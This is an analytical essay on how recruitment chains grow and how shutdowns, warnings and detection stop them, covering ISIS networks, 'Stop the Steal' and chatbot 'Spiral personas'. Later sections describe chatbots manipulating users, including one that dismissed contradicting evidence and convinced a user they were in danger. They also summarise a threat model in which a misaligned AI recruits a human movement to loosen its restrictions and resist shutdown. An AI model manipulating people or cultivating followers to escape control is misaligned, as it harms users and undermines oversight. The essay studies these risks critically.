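The model has two thresholds. If shutdowns are extremely rare, nearly all supporters end up in one huge group. Shutdowns must be more frequent to stop a piece of propaganda from spreading throughout the network:

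shutdown rate > merger rate × p/q

Here p is the chance that a follower passes the material to another, and q is the chance that a follower loses interest. If p is twice q, shutdowns have to happen at more than twice the rate of mergers.

Johnson and colleagues also conclude that breaking up small groups can prevent large ones from forming, and that, once the model includes the cost of a shutdown, this works better than targeting the largest groups. This agrees with the arithmetic of early action. But they tested the model mainly against the observed distribution of group sizes, and other models could produce a similar distribution. Nobody varied the shutdown rate to test whether the thresholds exist.

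Some groups also adapted by becoming harder to find or regrouping after a shutdown, and these groups tended to attract more followers. The researchers found neither shutdowns nor such adaptations among the civil protest groups they studied for comparison, which suggests that the pressure caused the adaptations. A response that works at first may therefore become less effective as groups learn from it.

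Moderators did not ban most individual followers. *Dynamical patterns in individual trajectories toward extremism* (2017) tracked 91,781 people on VKontakte, of whom 7,707, or 8.4%, later had their accounts banned for extreme support of ISIS. One person kept an account despite joining 34 groups that moderators eventually banned. If the banned people recruited as much as everyone else, even banning them before they recruited anyone would have lowered R by only 8.4%. The reduction would have been larger if the most extreme users also recruited the most.

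Falling activity is weak evidence that a crackdown has worked. *Contagion dynamics of extremist propaganda in social networks* (2017) describes a set of ISIS accounts on Twitter that posted more than 60,000 tweets a week in spring 2015, when suspensions were at their height, and then stopped posting. The researchers were following accounts that volunteers had reported to Twitter, so the drop shows that suspensions removed those accounts, but not whether supporters opened new ones that nobody reported.

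### "Stop the Steal"

After the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, supporters of Donald Trump gathered on Facebook under the slogan "Stop the Steal", falsely claiming that the election had been stolen from him. According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), Facebook employees were watching the movement with concern within hours of the polls closing. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that the original group gained over 300,000 members in 24 hours before Facebook removed it on 5 November.

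Facebook took about two days to stop one "Stop the Steal" group, but replacements were already appearing. The movement had been growing for 64 days when its supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days after the attack, BuzzFeed News still found 66 active "Stop the Steal" groups, the largest with 14,000 members.

An internal Facebook report, which BuzzFeed News published in full, explains why action took so long. Staff judged each group separately and could remove it only once it had broken enough rules, and many posts broke none. The company had rules against networks of fake accounts, but most of the people running these groups were real, and it had little policy for what the report calls "coordinated authentic harm". Staff recognised only after the attack that they were dealing with a single movement. The delay was mainly in deciding how to respond to what Facebook had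 already detected.

According to the same report, invitations brought in 67% of members, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of all invitations. Stopping those few inviters could have removed that 30%, but the movement would still have had other ways to grow, because most inviters had invited fewer than ten people and a third of members had joined without an invitation. Facebook limited how many people a user could invite, but the groups still grew substantially.

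Facebook's staff believed they did better with the Patriot Party, a movement that tried to recruit "Stop the Steal" supporters. They limited the features of groups that people joined in large numbers after a shutdown, and the new movement never grew as large. The report credits the faster response, but it also says that prominent "Stop the Steal" figures may not have wanted to break with the Republican Party, so the Patriot Party might have stayed small without any intervention. Facebook said the report was not definitive.

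### The cost of hiding

A group that hides from investigators also hides from potential recruits, which weakens its social proof. If a group has an R of 1.2 when its members recruit openly, and going underground lowers their success rate by a quarter, R falls to 0.9 and the chains die out even without arrests. Secrecy also makes it harder for leaders to control what their followers do.

This dilemma is less severe when recruits approach their own friends. The experiments on social proof suggest that the first few adherents account for most of the effect, so someone who knows three members may not care that thousands of others are hidden. Legal movements hardly face the dilemma, because they can display every member and publish their meeting times, and growth makes them more attractive without increasing the risk of police action.

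### Combining the frictions

Depletion, warnings and detection act together. As before, s is the share of the pool still open to joining. Let w be the share of those people whom warnings fully protect, and d the share of recruits whom somebody detects and stops. Undetected recruits do all the recruiting they otherwise would, and detected ones do a share θ of it. The average is (1 − d) + d·θ, or 1 − d(1 − θ), which has the same form as the formula that Fraser and colleagues derived for imperfect isolation. Recruitment can keep growing only if

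R·s·(1 − w)·[1 − d(1 − θ)] > 1

If R is 2, 90% of the pool is still open, and warnings protect 20% of those people, each recruit brings in an average of 1.44 others without detection. With θ at 0.6, stopping half of the recruits lowers this to 1.15, and the group still grows. Stopping 90% lowers it to 0.92, and the group shrinks. Each recruit brings in one other on average when d, the share of recruits stopped, is about 76%.

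With half of recruits detected, acting in half the time would also bring the result below one, lowering θ to 0.3 and the result to 0.94. Raising the warned share from 20% to 31% instead would bring it just below one. But if detected recruits have already done 70% of their recruiting when they are stopped, the group keeps growing even if every recruit is eventually stopped.

The formula assumes the frictions are independent, but they often aren't. A warning may prompt people to report recruiters, raising d as well as w. Investigators may also find prolific recruiters first, in which case stopping half of the recruits would prevent more than half of the recruiting.

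Published takedown figures are rarely enough to calculate d or θ. For example, WhatsApp announced in August 2025 that it had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. We would also need to know how many such accounts it missed to calculate d, and how many people the banned accounts had already reached to calculate θ.

Recruitment doesn't stop as soon as each recruit brings in fewer than one new person on average. If 1,000 recruits are active when that average falls to 0.92, and it stays there, their chains will bring in nearly 12,000 more people before dying out. If the same response had begun when only 60 were active, about 700 more would have joined.

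## AI as recruiter: self-spreading chatbot personas and what software changes

In the campaigns discussed so far, people did the recruiting, even when software carried their messages. In 2025, some ChatGPT users began recruiting on behalf of characters that the chatbot was playing. The independent researcher Adele Lopez described these cases that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She called the characters Spiral personas because they kept bringing up spirals. They also talked about recursion and AI consciousness. Many of these users posted texts online that could lead other people's chatbots to produce similar characters.

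Lopez read hundreds of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She guessed that the total was between 2,000 and a few tens of thousands. Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie* gives her estimate as about 10,000 at one point in 2025 and dates the first case she knows of to November 2024.

Lopez found few cases in early 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier, so the release alone can't explain the timing. She suspects that an update on 27 March triggered the rise. On 10 April, ChatGPT also became able to draw on past conversations, which users said strengthened the personas. A late-April update became notorious for flattering users, but it came too late to have started the rise.

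In a typical case, the user first came to believe that the chatbot had "awakened". Some weeks later, the user introduced the persona on Reddit in posts that the chatbot had mostly written. A project followed, such as a forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Some users published files for preserving a persona and moving it to another model, or prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing but AI text. Lopez cautions that the order and timing varied.

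These users were recruits in the sense used here, because they did some of what the chatbot's messages urged. Recruitment in this sense doesn't require a plan. Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without malicious intent, though she doesn't rule out something more deliberate.

Her study can't provide a success rate, because she could see only people who posted publicly and didn't know how many others had similar conversations. In a footnote to her post, she estimates that users started about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If those chats produced 10,000 cases, the rate would be very roughly one case per 1.6 million chats.

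She also could not measure R, because nobody recorded who had influenced whom. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, the non-profit CivAI found that about 30% of the personas it tracked went on to organise some kind of project. If only the users of those personas recruited, each would have had to bring in more than three others for R to exceed one. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* reports that many of the accounts got almost no response.

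### Contagion or a common source?

The personas may have spread from user to user. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a prompt someone else had shared. She tried a few of these prompts on GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, and about half produced a similar character.

Alternatively, GPT-4o may have produced the same persona independently for many similar users, much as people in the monkeypox study caught the virus from animals. That would explain why cases rose so suddenly. Some users were upset to find that others had published what they thought were their own insights. According to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes*, the chatbot usually raised the subject without being asked. Lopez herself wrote in the comments on her post that the model might mainly be producing the personas independently.

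Other models can produce such personas too. TechRepublic reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ends in August 2024, so it couldn't have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an experiment with texts that spread from one language model to another. Talk of resonance and consciousness kept appearing in these texts, although it seemed to have little to do with their content.

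The psychiatrist Joe Pierre favours a simpler explanation, according to Dagens PS's *Spiralism*. People readily attribute human qualities to computers, and a user and a chatbot that keep agreeing can drift further from reality. This explains how one person gets drawn in, but explaining why the cases are similar still requires a shared model or a shared text.

Both explanations could be partly right. One commenter compared the prompts to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold into a shape they could already take. Similarly, a prompt might trigger a persona without passing on much information. The person who shared the prompt would still have gained a recruit, and that recruit would count towards R. Fidelity would also look high, but only because everyone's chatbot supplied the same doctrine.

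Personas could also spread through training data. Lopez found that many manifestos were meant to influence future models. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how easily this can happen. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later told users that it was real. But the generation time would be long, because a company has to train a new model before the text can affect anyone through it.

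Complete chat logs would help distinguish these explanations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows that researchers can obtain logs of related conversations, including many about AI sentience. Researchers would need to know whether each user had seen someone else's prompt or visited a Spiral forum before the persona appeared. The share of cases that began with another user's prompt would then give a rough estimate of R, as in the monkeypox study. If an odd phrase from one user's prompt reappeared in later cases, that would also be evidence of contagion.

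OpenAI's records could provide a stronger test if the March update reached some users before others. If the update was the common source, cases should have risen first among the users who had it. If there was also contagion, cases should have appeared among those users' friends and readers too, even those without the update.

Lopez's 115 cases would be a poor sample for estimating R because she found them through public posts, which leaves out users who never told anyone about their persona. The newsletter experiment had the same problem.

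### After GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but after protests it restored access for paying users within days. Lopez saw a clear decline in Spiral activity that month. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Many Spiral accounts went quiet after that, although according to SMARTmania, Lopez estimated that about half were still active.

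This fits the view that GPT-4o was the main source, but the surviving accounts don't settle the question, because existing recruits can stay active after their source has gone and users had already moved personas to models from Google, Anthropic and other companies. A count of new cases after February, with a record of how each one began, would be more informative.

### Does the comparison with parasites predict anything?

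*Persona Parasitology*, an essay responding to Lopez, makes four predictions and proposes checking the first in late 2026. It treats the text pattern that spreads as a parasite and the persona as a symptom. A parasite that needs a healthy host to spread tends to evolve to do less harm than one that can spread without its host. By analogy, personas that depend on a long private relationship should become less harmful than those that spread through online posts or training data.

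The first prediction is that distinct strains will develop for different routes of spread, such as private relationships and public posting. As of October 2026, the evidence leans against it. News reports still describe a single movement with a common vocabulary, and according to the essay, such uniformity is evidence against strong selection. But strains could take longer to diverge if few people are affected, according to the essay, and few people seem to be.

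The second prediction is that useful behaviour, such as sharing prompts and campaigning for AI rights, will last, while decorative features such as spirals will change. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece, describes a movement called Robotheism, whose followers use "sacred prompts" to awaken a god in their chatbots. This fits the prediction if Robotheism descends from the Spiral personas, but it may have arisen separately. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still puts the spiral at the centre of this imagery in August 2026. The essay that made the prediction allows that spirals might be useful, so their survival is weak evidence against the prediction.

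The third prediction is that if companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months. The accounts that survived GPT-4o's removal could be a sign of resilience, but moving to another model doesn't make a persona subtler. Lopez found users exchanging encoded messages before the removal, so the messages can't have been a response to it. The prediction is also hard to refute, because nobody would notice a sufficiently subtle persona.

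The fourth prediction is that cases will divide into mild and severe ones, with fewer in between. Nobody has measured harm across enough cases to test this, and the essay makes this prediction with the least confidence.

The essay also warns about text that spreads between AI systems without human help, because texts that are harmless to people would then have no advantage over harmful ones. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, describes a channel that now exists for this: Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gained 1.5 million registered accounts within four days of opening in January 2026. Agents there appear to have created a religion called Crustafarianism, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many agents took it up or whether it affected people.

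### Would a misaligned AI build a movement?

The Spiral personas spread without any known plan. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers didn't intend, that recruits people deliberately because it can't yet seize power by force. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For a long time, AI systems will understand people extremely well but be unable to take physical control without a serious risk that someone shuts them down.
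2. A society's values can change quickly, and they determine what it allows AI to do.
3. Perhaps 25% to 30% of people readily adopt fanatical new beliefs, so an AI could win them over first.
4. Institutions will support or profit from a following of that size.
5. Richer and more powerful people will then join out of conviction or self-interest.
6. The AI can therefore get its restrictions loosened without breaking them.

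The essay adds two ways success could speed up recruitment. A movement that brings its members money, friends or meaning attracts more people, and the capable organisers among them help it provide more of these benefits. This combines chain recruitment with a network effect. A larger following also makes it politically harder to act against the movement, so it would face less friction as it grew.

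The essay accepts that its first premise is uncertain. If AI systems advance quickly from persuading people to seizing power, they will have no need for a movement. The argument also depends on one system being far ahead of the rest, since rivals would compete for the same followers. On the other hand, a commenter points out that the AI wouldn't need to be misaligned, because a company could tell it to win people over.

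The third premise has the least support. The essay bases its figure on a general impression of history, and people who are open to fanatical beliefs don't all adopt the same ones. Religious and political movements would already be competing for these people.

One objection is that building a movement could alarm people as much as trying to seize power. The essay replies that an AI could proceed in small, subtle steps, and that individuals have risen from obscurity to lead nations. But those individuals are rare successes, and secrecy would hide some of the success that is supposed to attract followers. Capable organisers are also limited in number, so if the most able join early, each later recruit adds less and growth slows. Like a pyramid scheme, a movement would need outside income to make its average member richer.

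### What software does to each factor in R

Cheap conversations between an AI and strangers increase direct recruitment but don't change any of the three factors in R. The number of people willing to talk may still limit direct recruitment. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, fewer than one in 100 people who saw the advertisement held even a short conversation with the chatbot. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users doesn't face this limit.

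The evidence that software can raise the success rate has become stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But a donation is a single act, while a recruit may have to give up evenings or friends for years. Personal ties also make a much larger difference than skill with strangers. Tripling the Mormon missionaries' door-to-door success rate would raise it from 0.1% to 0.3%, still far below the 7% or 8% they achieved with people referred by a member. A more persuasive AI raises R only if it also helps recruits win over others.

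A chatbot can keep encouraging every member to bring in a friend, which could raise the share who recruit. What members believe about the chatbot may matter more than its reminders. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that many users thought they were helping a sentient being in distress, which would be reason enough to post on its behalf.

Continued contact with a chatbot may also make recruits less likely to heed warnings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes a user who showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something suppressed. But long contact also gives a chatbot more chances to make mistakes, and Lopez reports that users most often broke free after too blatant a lie.

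Every recruit can talk to the same model, so the message doesn't have to pass through a long chain of people retelling it, although models alter messages too.

Coaching increases the number of approaches, because a recruit can post far more messages when a chatbot writes them. One former user recalled that the chatbot constantly offered to turn its texts into pamphlets. But the quality of the approaches may fall. Moderators of ordinary forums soon shut down the flood of Spiral posts, and the users set up their own forums, where they mostly met people who already agreed with them.

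In the earlier example, a fifth of recruits each approach 15 people and 4% of those join, so R is 0.12. If AI doubles all three factors, R rises eightfold to 0.96, still slightly below one. If it doubles the first two but the success rate falls to 1% because people ignore machine-written appeals, R is 0.12 again.

### The off switch

A recruiter that runs on a company's computers is easier to stop than a human movement, because the company can end every conversation on the same day without having to find the recruits. But the company must first notice the problem and decide to act. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for, on 15 April 2025. The wave of Spiral personas had begun about two weeks earlier.

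Users may also resist a model's removal. The campaign to keep GPT-4o delayed its final removal from ChatGPT by about six months. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of them and of practical dependence in about 13%. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used a larger collection and classified 6,262 posts as being about collective action, or about 11% of those it could sort by theme. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

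The campaign only weakly supports the idea that an AI could protect itself with a following. Many users just wanted to keep a tool they relied on, and Phonandroid notes that it is hard to link the protests directly to Spiralism. A petition against the removal gained 23,892 signatures, but OpenAI still retired the model once few people used it.

Switching off a model is less effective if people can use another one. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, so no company can recall it.

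### Does cheap direct contact make chains unnecessary?

If software can hold millions of conversations, a recruiter may not need its recruits to recruit others. The Spiral personas could be an example, since a tiny success rate across billions of chats would produce thousands of cases without any contagion.

The table compares three campaigns that use chains with a direct campaign of one million conversations a month and a 0.1% success rate. It doesn't account for dropout or the shrinking pool of potential recruits.

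| Campaign | Recruits after one year | Recruits after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recruitment only | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Direct recruitment plus chains with an R of 0.5 | 22,000 | 46,000 |
| Chains from 100 people, R of 1.2, one month per generation | 4,850 | 47,200 |
| Chains from 100 people, R of 1.2, six months per generation | 364 | 744 |

The direct campaign stays ahead of the faster chain for 19 months and the slower one for nearly 16 years. With an R of 0.5, total recruits eventually reach twice the number recruited directly. A recruiter could also double the total by holding twice as many conversations, which may be easier than training recruits to recruit if conversations are cheap and enough people are willing to have them.

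Chains can still reach people who would never discuss joining a group with a chatbot but might listen to a friend. They may also continue after the provider shuts down the model. If that happens after a year, the direct campaign stops at 12,000 recruits. The faster chain has only 4,850, but it keeps growing if its members can recruit without the software. If they relied on the chatbot to encourage them and write their messages, R might fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The newest generation of about 890 people would then lead to roughly 1,340 more recruits before the chains died out.
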